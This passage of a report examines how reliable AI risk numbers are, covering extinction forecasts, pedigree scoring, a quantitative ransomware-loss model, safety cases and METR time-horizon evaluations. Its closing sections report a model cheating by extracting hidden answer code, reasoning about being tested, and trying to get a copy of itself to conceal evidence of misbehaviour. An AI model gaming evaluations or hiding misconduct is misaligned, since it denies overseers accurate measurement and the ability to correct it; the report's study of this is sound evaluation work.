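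The experts were less wrong about AI, but that doesn't establish that their higher probability of extinction is the better one. Progress on benchmarks affects how soon powerful AI arrives, and the 2023 sceptics already thought it very likely to arrive by 2100. Whether it would then kill everyone depends on its goals and on how society responds, and mathematics benchmarks don't test forecasts of either. The unexpectedly fast progress does make the panel's rapid scenario more likely than forecasters in 2022 would have thought, which is a reason to raise a low estimate somewhat.

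The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that participant's view of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Accurate forecasters did not cluster around one answer for 2100, so their accuracy gives policymakers no reason to give one answer more weight. More tournament questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9 per cent probability and superforecasters 1 per cent.

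### A pedigree matrix for a probability

The standard NUSAP matrix does not suit these numbers, because nobody can measure an extinction that has not happened. A matrix for expert probabilities needs other criteria, such as these:

| Score | Clarity of the event | Relevant track record | Explicit reasoning | Independence of respondents | Stability under rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A published rule settles every case | Accurate on the same kind of event over a similar period | Others can repeat the calculation from tested data | Varied people, separate answers, separate evidence | Answers barely change |
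| 3 | Definite event, but its cause needs judgement | Accurate on closely related events | Published steps, each with a probability and evidence | Varied people, separate answers, shared evidence | Answers change by up to half |
| 2 | Written definition that readers often confuse with another | Accurate on short-term questions in the same field | Published arguments without probabilities for the steps | Varied people who discussed the question first | Answers about double |
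| 1 | Loose phrase with several meanings | Short-term record with no known link to long-term accuracy | Brief comments | People from one community, or chosen for their views | Answers change several-fold |
| 0 | Undefined "doom" | None | Number alone | One person | Answers change tenfold or more |

Scorers need a separate code for missing information, as in Boone's matrix. A scorer who does not know whether anyone has tried another wording should enter a question mark instead of a 0.

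The number of respondents is not one of the criteria, because a large group can still share one source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models probably learned from much the same text, including articles that quote the human surveys, so their agreement adds little to what those surveys already found.

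The AI experts' 3 per cent from the 2022 tournament might score as follows:

- **Clarity, 3.** Extinction is a definite event, but somebody would have to judge whether AI caused it.
- **Track record, 1.** The experts have a record on short-term questions, and the institute found no link between that record and views about 2100.
- **Reasoning, 2.** The institute published the participants' arguments in detail, but they did not use quantitative models.
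- **Independence, 2.** The participants came from several fields and spent months discussing the questions.
- **Stability, 2.** The nearest test is the AI Impacts survey, where a change of wording doubled the median among similar people.

The scores add up to 10 out of 20, so the full NUSAP line is:

3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, middle half of experts 0.25–12% [0.5] {3, 1, 2, 2, 2}

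These scores are illustrative. They come from applying an untested matrix once, and a panel of scorers could easily disagree with them. Someone who thinks AI experts belong to a like-minded community might give 1 for independence. The discussion is also a reason for both higher and lower scores, since it probably improved the experts' reasoning but made their answers less independent.

The average is not informative, because it equals the 0.5 that Costanza and colleagues gave to the 1980s warming forecast, which scientists could check against thermometers within a few decades. The 1 for track record is much more useful to a minister, because it shows a weakness that further discussion among the experts would not fix.

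The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent gets almost the same scores, because it came from the same questions and discussions, and their short-term record was equally good. The pedigree cannot help readers choose between two numbers that differ eightfold, but it can distinguish the tournament from a bare survey. The AI Impacts median of 5 per cent would lose points for clarity, because people disagree about what counts as disempowerment, and for reasoning, because the number comes without an argument.

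### The case against using the numbers

In the 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic only by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do, by calculating it from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust their judgement.

Counting past cases can't give a probability of human extinction from AI because there are no similar cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but we can't learn much from either about whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Theory can't give a probability either, because AI risk depends on technology and politics, and nobody has equations for these like the ones used for asteroids. Scientists can work out how often large asteroid impacts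 happen from thousands of small ones, and can estimate from nuclear tests how large an impact would block out the sun.

That leaves judgement, which people normally trust because of a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show that a track record cannot justify this trust for rare events. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of everything. A second forecaster gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1 per cent, even for an event with a one in a million chance. To be 95 per cent sure of telling them apart by their results, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. A forecaster can therefore overstate the risk of extinction by a factor of ten thousand and still have an excellent record.

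Narayanan and Kapoor also think the errors are mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The common logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. After a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters may start from them.

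The thought experiment is convincing, and it means that no forecast of extinction could earn a 4 in the track record column. The claim about bias is weaker, because the essay gives plausible reasons for errors in one direction but sets aside reasons for errors in the other. The later results also count against its advice to trust superforecasters over AI experts, if anyone. The two groups were equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters were worse on AI.

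### The case for keeping them

Scott Alexander had already defended such probabilities in the Astral Codex Ten essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He first makes the familiar argument that words are vaguer than numbers. A space agency might plan differently for a 5 per cent chance of a Mars landing than for a 25 per cent chance, and "unlikely" could mean either. Good forecasters' numbers are also informative, since events to which they give 20 per cent happen about 20 per cent of the time, and rounding their figures makes them less accurate.

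His second argument starts from the same observation as Keynes's urn example, but uses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias. Alexander concludes that a probability does not describe how much its author knows and does not need to. He can likewise answer "no" both when asked whether vaccines cause autism and when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, although dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and the second rests on the lack of any reason to think it does. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

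This is a good defence of using probabilities, but it does not justify printing them alone, since readers of a published report usually cannot ask follow-up questions. Alexander grants that experts hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, and much more lightly than those about coins. His evidence of accuracy comes from near-term questions, such as impeachments, and the thought experiment about rare events shows why that evidence does not carry over to extinction.

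### What a low score settles

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that people can give probabilities to unique events, but they object to using the ones for AI catastrophe in public policy. They had already informally rated these forecasts as poor on two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's three measures, the quality of the evidence and the extent to which reasonable people agree. Alexander does not claim that the evidence for the forecasts is strong, so neither side would learn anything new from a low pedigree score.

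They disagree about how a government should act on a badly supported number. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people affected, such as those who would lose access to openly released AI models. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that the risk could also be high, and that governments should want policies that do good in that case too. Neither principle follows from a score, because each is a view about who must prove their case. Lohn's separate figures for belief and plausibility would not settle that choice either.

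Keynes's point about thin evidence also implies that a low score is no reason to ignore the danger. Some of the sceptics in the 2023 project were worried despite their low estimates. One wrote that a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance.

The matrix does help with the smaller question of how to print these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they praise the tournament for doing so while dismissing bare survey averages. Alexander expects people to ask for the same information. Printing a pedigree beside each number would give it to both sides.

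As with the attack estimate, it would be better still to print what could change the number. To show how informative the best questions were, Rosenberg and colleagues described a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks a certain finding has a 20 per cent chance of emerging by 2030. If the finding emerges, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2 per cent, and if not, it rises to 29.7 per cent.

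A briefing could give the tournament's estimate without the notation: "In 2022, the median AI expert in a forecasting tournament gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and half of the experts gave between 0.25 and 12 per cent. Skilled general forecasters, whose short-term predictions were about as accurate, gave 0.38 per cent. Nobody has a track record of predicting events like this."

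## Rating modelled estimates and safety cases

Unlike the tournament's forecasts, a modelled estimate comes from a calculation, so critics can challenge each step. Engineers have used such estimates to assess reactors and aircraft for decades, and a group at SaferAI, a French non-profit, has now tried the method on AI.

### From attack steps to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

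1. Choose scenarios. In cybersecurity, their types of attacker, target and attack give 560 combinations, and analysts keep the most plausible and important.
2. Break each scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI, using statistics and past incidents.
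4. Choose a measurable sign of what AI can do, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task.
6. Run a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the ranges.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine cyberattack models this way. One concerns gangs of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in a public web application, steal data, encrypt the firm's systems and demand a ransom. These are the inputs without AI:

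| Input | Low | Most likely | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.8% | 6.4% | 22% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.35m | $0.8m | $1.9m |

The 6.4 per cent is the product of the probabilities of nine steps, including a 60 per cent chance of getting in and a 50 per cent chance of running malicious code once inside. The low and high figures for success are approximated from the ranges for those steps. Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

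To add the effect of AI, the team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each had to make about 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. Because this took so long, the team also had a language model play five experts with different backgrounds, and used only these simulated experts for the other eight models.

Based on simulated experts' answers, the ransomware model gives yearly damage of between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion if gangs had the best AI of late 2025. The published table gives the lower figure to a hundredth of a cent, as $8,803,585.3608.

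### Scoring the ransomware model

Murray and colleagues derive the figure of 10 gangs from a chain of assumptions. They start with 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware that other people develop. They assume that roughly a third of these are ten-person gangs, that 40 per cent of those gangs attack small firms, that 40 per cent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 per cent of those get in through a software flaw. The first share is a guess, and industry statistics loosely support the other three, although the sources cited on data theft range from 30 to 96 per cent of attacks.

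The figure of 700 affiliates assumes three large ransomware brands with 150 affiliates each and five smaller ones with 50 each, although the team puts the number of active brands at around 80. If the other 72 had ten affiliates each, the total would be 1,420 and the yearly damage would double to about $207 million. The low and high figures of 1 and 40 gangs come from changing the shares while keeping the 700 fixed, so the range doesn't cover uncertainty about the number of affiliates.

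The cost figure is better. It relies mainly on a survey in which firms of about the right size reported what they spent on recovery, although the survey asked about each firm's worst attack and may overstate the typical one. Scoring all four inputs on the standard pedigree matrix might give this:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical | Method | Validation | Average | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
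| Number of gangs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 52% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.38 | 24% |
| Attempts per gang | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 14% |
| Cost per attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 11% |

Another scorer could easily rate any of these a point higher or lower. The validation scores reflect the team's one outside check. If every affiliate earned what the model implies, the whole industry would collect about $600 million in ransoms a year. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million for 2024. This somewhat supports the estimates of attempts, success rate and ransom, which together determine what each affiliate earns. It is also some evidence against a total as high as 1,420 affiliates. But the number of gangs making this attack cancels out of the calculation, so the check would give the same result with 1 gang or 40.

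The last column roughly estimates each input's influence. Because the model multiplies its inputs, influence depends on the ratio of each input's high value to its low value, which is 40 for the gangs, about 12 for success, 7 for attempts and 5 for cost. Each input's share is the square of the logarithm of its ratio, divided by the sum of these squares for all the inputs. This calculation assumes that the inputs are independent and that their ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

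The diagnostic diagram plots each input's influence against the weakness of its pedigree. The number of gangs is in the top right corner, where inputs are dangerous because they are influential and have a weak pedigree. The chance of success also has a weak pedigree but only moderate influence. The attempts and the cost both have little influence, and the attempts have a weak pedigree while the cost has a middling one.

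Murray and colleagues measured influence differently, across all nine models, and concluded that the four factors contribute about equally to the uncertainty. If they are right, no single factor stands out as dangerous, but three of the four still have weak pedigrees.

The width of the final range also depends on how candid the analyst is about the weakest input. With the ranges above, the same shortcut gives yearly damage of about $8 million to $1.3 billion. An analyst who entered 10 gangs as a fixed number would get about $17 million to $600 million. A minister might prefer this much narrower range, but it is narrower only because the analyst treated a guess as a fact.

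With a pedigree table, the minister would see the need to fund a better count of gangs before a better survey of recovery costs. Such a count may be feasible, since police have seized the servers of LockBit, a large ransomware brand, and a later leak showed that 75 affiliates had logged in to its system.

### Real and simulated experts

The AI part of the model has weaker support than any of the four inputs. No data connect a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, so the link is a judgement. The team had no closer measure, so it used a benchmark of hacking puzzles to estimate how AI would affect ransom payments, and it concedes that the benchmark and the payments are probably not closely related.

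The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with each other more, perhaps only because one language model playing five people does not produce five independent opinions.

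Some of the simulation's results had little to do with evidence. In two of the nine models, giving attackers the best AI of late 2025 reduced the expected damage. This was partly because the simulated experts' estimates allowed for AI tools slowing skilled attackers down. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI baseline, which removed the rare, very damaging outcomes and so lowered the average. A minister who saw only the result might conclude that AI makes elite espionage less harmful.

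The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions and offers them as a starting point for criticism. The ransomware model makes criticism easy because anyone who doubts its figure of 700 affiliates can replace it and see how the result changes, which isn't possible when an expert just says "10 per cent".

### Six levels of treating uncertainty

The 1996 article *Uncertainties in Risk Analysis*, by Stanford engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, distinguishes six ways of handling uncertainty. The ransomware examples below are invented, except for the $102 million figure.

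| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whether the hazard exists | AI could help ransomware gangs |
| 1 | The worst case | Every small firm is attacked in one year |
| 2 | A plausible upper limit | $5 billion a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | $102 million a year |
| 4 | One risk curve, giving the chance that damage exceeds each amount | 10% chance of more than $1 billion next year |
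| 5 | Several risk curves, showing how much experts or models disagree | 2 to 30% chance of more than $1 billion next year, depending on the expert |

A higher level takes more work and is not always worth it. If a hazard is cheap to remove, knowing that it exists is enough. A worst case is harder to use, because someone can usually imagine a worse one, and it does not help decide how much to spend.

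The SaferAI simulation falls between levels. It gives more than a best estimate, because its range reflects the experts' uncertainty about average yearly damage. But it leaves out how much damage varies from year to year, so it can't give the probability of a year with a billion dollars in damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer such a probability, and that rare disasters could account for much of the expected harm.

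The levels describe how an analyst treats uncertainty, not how good the evidence is. A full set of risk curves drawn from the guess of 700 affiliates would still be at level 5, so a reader needs both the level and the pedigree.

### The reactor study of 1975

In 1975, the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), prepared by a team under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team used event trees, which trace what could follow from a fault such as a broken pipe, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. By combining failure rates for pumps, valves and operators, it estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with the danger from meteorites.

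Critics objected to the ranges around these figures, partly because of how the study handled failures with a common cause. Suppose each of two safety pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts, but if one flood would disable both, the figure could be close to one in 1,000. The study often took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here about one in 32,000. This is a compromise between two assumptions and uses no further evidence about the pumps.

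The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or too low, but that the study's error bounds were greatly understated. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty through the calculation. It also found the study very hard to follow and the executive summary a poor description of its contents.

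In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It did not abandon event trees and fault trees, which the Lewis group had praised and wanted regulators to use more, especially to decide which safety problems deserved attention.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but the Rasmussen study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The study's ranking of dangers had been useful even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable. The Commission later repeated the analysis for five plants, treating uncertainty more carefully and using formal expert elicitation, and published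 the results in 1990.

SaferAI's team similarly suggests using its models to set priorities but not exact figures. The nuclear precedent supports this only in part, because nuclear engineers had failure records for many of their components to inform their rankings. A ranking of AI risks that depends on simulated experts could be wrong for the same reasons as the totals, as the espionage result shows.

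### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why engineers can't apply the nuclear method to AI unchanged. A power station consists of parts with known or modelled failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into such parts. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, so any list of failures is incomplete.

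Their version starts from the system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools. Assessors trace how each could lead to harm in society, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

The bands avoid the false precision of a figure like $8,803,585.3608, but they become very wide when analysts multiply them. Suppose the chance that an AI system has a dangerous ability is between 10 and 100 per cent, and the chances that someone then misuses it and that the misuse causes a disaster are each between 1 and 10 per cent. The overall chance is then between one in 100,000 and one in 100. Each extra step of this kind widens the range by another factor of ten, so a more detailed analysis can look less certain than a crude one.

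Two risks can also share a band even if one rating is based on incident records and the other on a discussion among three people. The workbook includes prompts for the information that would distinguish them, but a minister who sees only the report card may never read it. The executive summary of the reactor study caused a similar problem.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend using risk models as evidence within safety cases. They argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because a safety case is meant to support a claim and need not list everything that could go wrong.

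*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument for the claim "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". One part says that if criminals used the system for a new kind of attack, the developer would notice and take the system offline within seven days. This depends on three smaller claims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would then update the safety case within five days, and they would switch the system off within one more.

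Each of the three claims needs evidence and a reason why that evidence is sufficient. The argument also needs a reason why the three claims add up to seven days. This makes seven components, and the argument fails if any of them is wrong. Barrett and colleagues combine the probabilities that each component is correct in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes that the components are independent. The "sum of doubts" method adds up each component's chance of being wrong and subtracts the total from 100 per cent, which gives the lowest possible confidence.

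If every component has a 95 per cent chance of being right, the product method gives 70 per cent overall and the sum of doubts gives 65. To reach 95 per cent overall, each component would need about 99.3 per cent under either method. These components form only one fragment of a much larger case, and the authors doubt that developers could justify such high probabilities for claims about future events.

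The arithmetic is probably too pessimistic in some cases. If all the doubts have the same cause, such as an understaffed security team, the claims would tend to be true or false together, and the overall confidence could be as high as 95 per cent. Every extra claim with any doubt attached also lowers the overall confidence, so a developer could raise it by leaving claims out. A regulator who compared safety cases by this figure would favour the less careful ones.

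Developers have another reason to overrate their own arguments, since they want to release the product. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that people inside and outside the company search for "defeaters", meaning reasons why the argument might fail. They had a language model estimate how likely each of eight defeaters was to hold up, and seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. Repeating the procedure ten times changed the estimates by only a few points, but a model with a consistent bias would also give repeatable results.

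### Four readings instead of one

Barrett and colleagues also recommend that developers show confidence visually to executives, who may have little technical background. A single dial would repeat the mistake of the bare number. Their procedure examines the evidence, the logic of the argument and the probabilities separately, and expert estimates can also reveal disagreement, so a display could give four readings side by side. For the seven-day claim, it might look like this:

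| Reading | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the evidence | Weak | Victims may keep attacks secret, and a successful drill may not show what staff would do in a real emergency |
| Quality of the argument | Moderate | The three deadlines add up to seven days, but the same people may have to meet all of them |
| Expert agreement | Unknown | No human panel has judged the claims |
| Numerical confidence | 0 to 20% | The sum of doubts gives 0 and the product gives 20, using the paper's example probabilities |

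The grades for evidence and argument are illustrative. Separate readings are more useful than an average like those in the pedigree table, because each suggests a different remedy. Weak evidence calls for better monitoring or a more realistic drill, a weak argument calls for a separate team, and an unknown level of agreement calls for a panel.

The last row needs the most care because a reader who sees "weak" beside "20 per cent" may discount the estimate twice for the same weakness, as with the IPCC's "likely, with medium confidence". A developer could prevent this by stating which doubts the percentage already includes. A regulator could also ignore the percentage and require every row above it to reach a minimum grade, so that a strong argument could not make up for missing evidence.

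## Rating capability evaluations

SaferAI's ransomware model relies on a benchmark score, so any weakness in the score carries over into the estimated losses. Capability evaluations vary greatly in quality, though they look more solid than expert guesses because they count successes on an actual test. A reader who sees only the score can't tell whether it came from a careful trial or a quick quiz.

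METR, a non-profit, publishes one of the best-known scores, a "time horizon" that expresses the ability of leading AI models in hours of human work. The 2023 forecasters considered METR's findings as a possible crux.

### What a time horizon measures

A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that METR expects the model to complete in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark the results. METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it had no reliable times, it used estimates.

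The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b × ln(h ÷ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 1/2. For an 80 per cent chance of success, p ÷ (1 − p) is 4, so t is h ÷ 4^(1/b).

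*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method, found that 80 per cent horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50 per cent horizons, which implies that b is about 0.86. With that value, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 10 hours would complete 88 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 40-hour tasks.

People often misread the number. A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 10 hours. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster, so the number doesn't mean that the model works alone for 10 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do 10 hours of an experienced employee's work, because the professionals METR hires know nothing about the project beforehand, and their times are closer to those of a freelancer or a new recruit.

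A model with a 50 per cent horizon of a given length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for misuse because a criminal can try again. If every attempt at every task had an even chance of success, five attempts would be enough to complete 97 per cent of the tasks. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third, five attempts would be enough for only about 66 per cent.

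### What the published interval covers

METR publishes a 95 per cent interval with each horizon. It calculates the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly redrawing the data at random and refitting the curve to see how much the horizon moves. The interval reflects chance in which tasks are in the suite and how each attempt went, but the calculation treats the human times as exact.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of also treating the human times as uncertain. This widened the intervals by only 14 per cent. But if the times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from each other, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

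The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the growth rate stays the same. The trend is therefore better supported than any single model's horizon. The trend could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

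The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

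The 80 per cent horizon adds less information than it seems to, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable numbers, h and b. METR (2026) notes that a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

These are some of the 50 per cent horizons published since GPT-5 came out:

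| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week | – |

The Opus figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human completion times for many of those are guesses. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, according to METR's announcement of the current version (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

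METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. These capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to its full title. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months.

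The most instructive entry is GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that this OpenAI model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how the analyst treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
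| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | – |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. The interval is this wide because excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that breaks into the answer file has shown a skill that would worry a security agency, though not that it can write the software.

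METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. To judge that conclusion, an official would need a rating for those scores too.

### A pedigree matrix for evaluations

The standard NUSAP matrix has no place for cheating or for a model that tries less hard than it could. A matrix for capability evaluations needs criteria such as these:

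| Score | Realism | Elicitation | Statistical rigour | Independence | Outcome checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The people, tasks and setting of concern | Several expert teams, and extra effort no longer helps | Many varied tasks, and a range that covers the main analytical choices | Outside tester with full access and the right to publish everything | Scores have repeatedly predicted events outside the test |
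| 3 | Realistic work in a simplified setting | Expert team that tunes the tools and looks for deliberate underperformance | Many varied tasks, and a range that covers chance only | Outside tester who publishes freely but needs the developer's cooperation | Scores roughly match one good outside measure |
| 2 | Selected parts of the work | Limited tuning | A range based on few or similar tasks | Outside tester whose findings the developer can block or cut | Scores roughly match an indirect measure |
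| 1 | Related knowledge, such as exam questions | Default settings | Defensible choices change the result several-fold | Developer, with published methods | Scores clearly differ from outside measures |
| 0 | No clear relation | Signs of underperformance that nobody investigated | One figure without a range | Developer, with only the score published | Nobody has checked |

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability, for example by giving it better tools or more attempts. In the last column, a failed check scores higher than no check because an official can correct for a known gap.

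### Clean tasks and messy work

Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark, and the 2025 paper found that models did much worse on less structured work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two newer tests of judgement. In one, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

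Developers' training choices can widen the gap. *How to game the METR plot* observes that many of the tasks that counted most in the older suite were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies deliberately train their models to do. This training gives a model real skill at those tasks, but it also makes the score a worse guide to work that developers haven't trained for.

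Two checks against real work suggest that the gap is large. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

The other check uses data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance in their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared these data with METR-style horizons for an 80 per cent chance of success. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, although Naam extrapolated the METR-style horizons from Epoch's index instead of using direct measurements.

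Part of this gap arises because the two horizons are measured in different people's hours. An OpenAI researcher who knows the project may need three hours for something that would take a freelancer several days. Staff may also give the agents harder tasks as the agents improve. But these explanations would not help a minister who took "a work week" to mean a week of an employee's work.

### Best performance and consistent performance

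A model can get a question right once and wrong the next time, as GPT-5 did on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly on a single try, but only 80 correctly five times in a row. Its failure rate is 5 per cent on the first measure and 20 per cent on the second.

A benchmark that reports only a model's near-best performance leaves out its worst. Which one a policymaker needs depends on the danger. Someone who wants to build a weapon can discard bad answers if they can recognise them, so the model's best performance matters more. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients has to worry about the model's worst performance. A benchmark of best performance might deserve a 2 for realism in a report on weapons and a 1 in a report on hospitals, even with the same test and score.

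A tester needs about 300 attempts without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model fails less than 1 per cent of the time. This is one reason METR does not report a 99 per cent time horizon. Another is that a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### Models that suspect a test

A score shows what a model did under test, and a model may realise that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that suspects it is being tested could behave better than usual in a test of its behaviour, or hide what it can do in a capability evaluation.

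Suspicion alone doesn't show that a model changed its behaviour, so testers have to look for other signs. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

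This method works only while a model's written reasoning reveals its intentions. OpenAI told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and disclosed such behaviour, but said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

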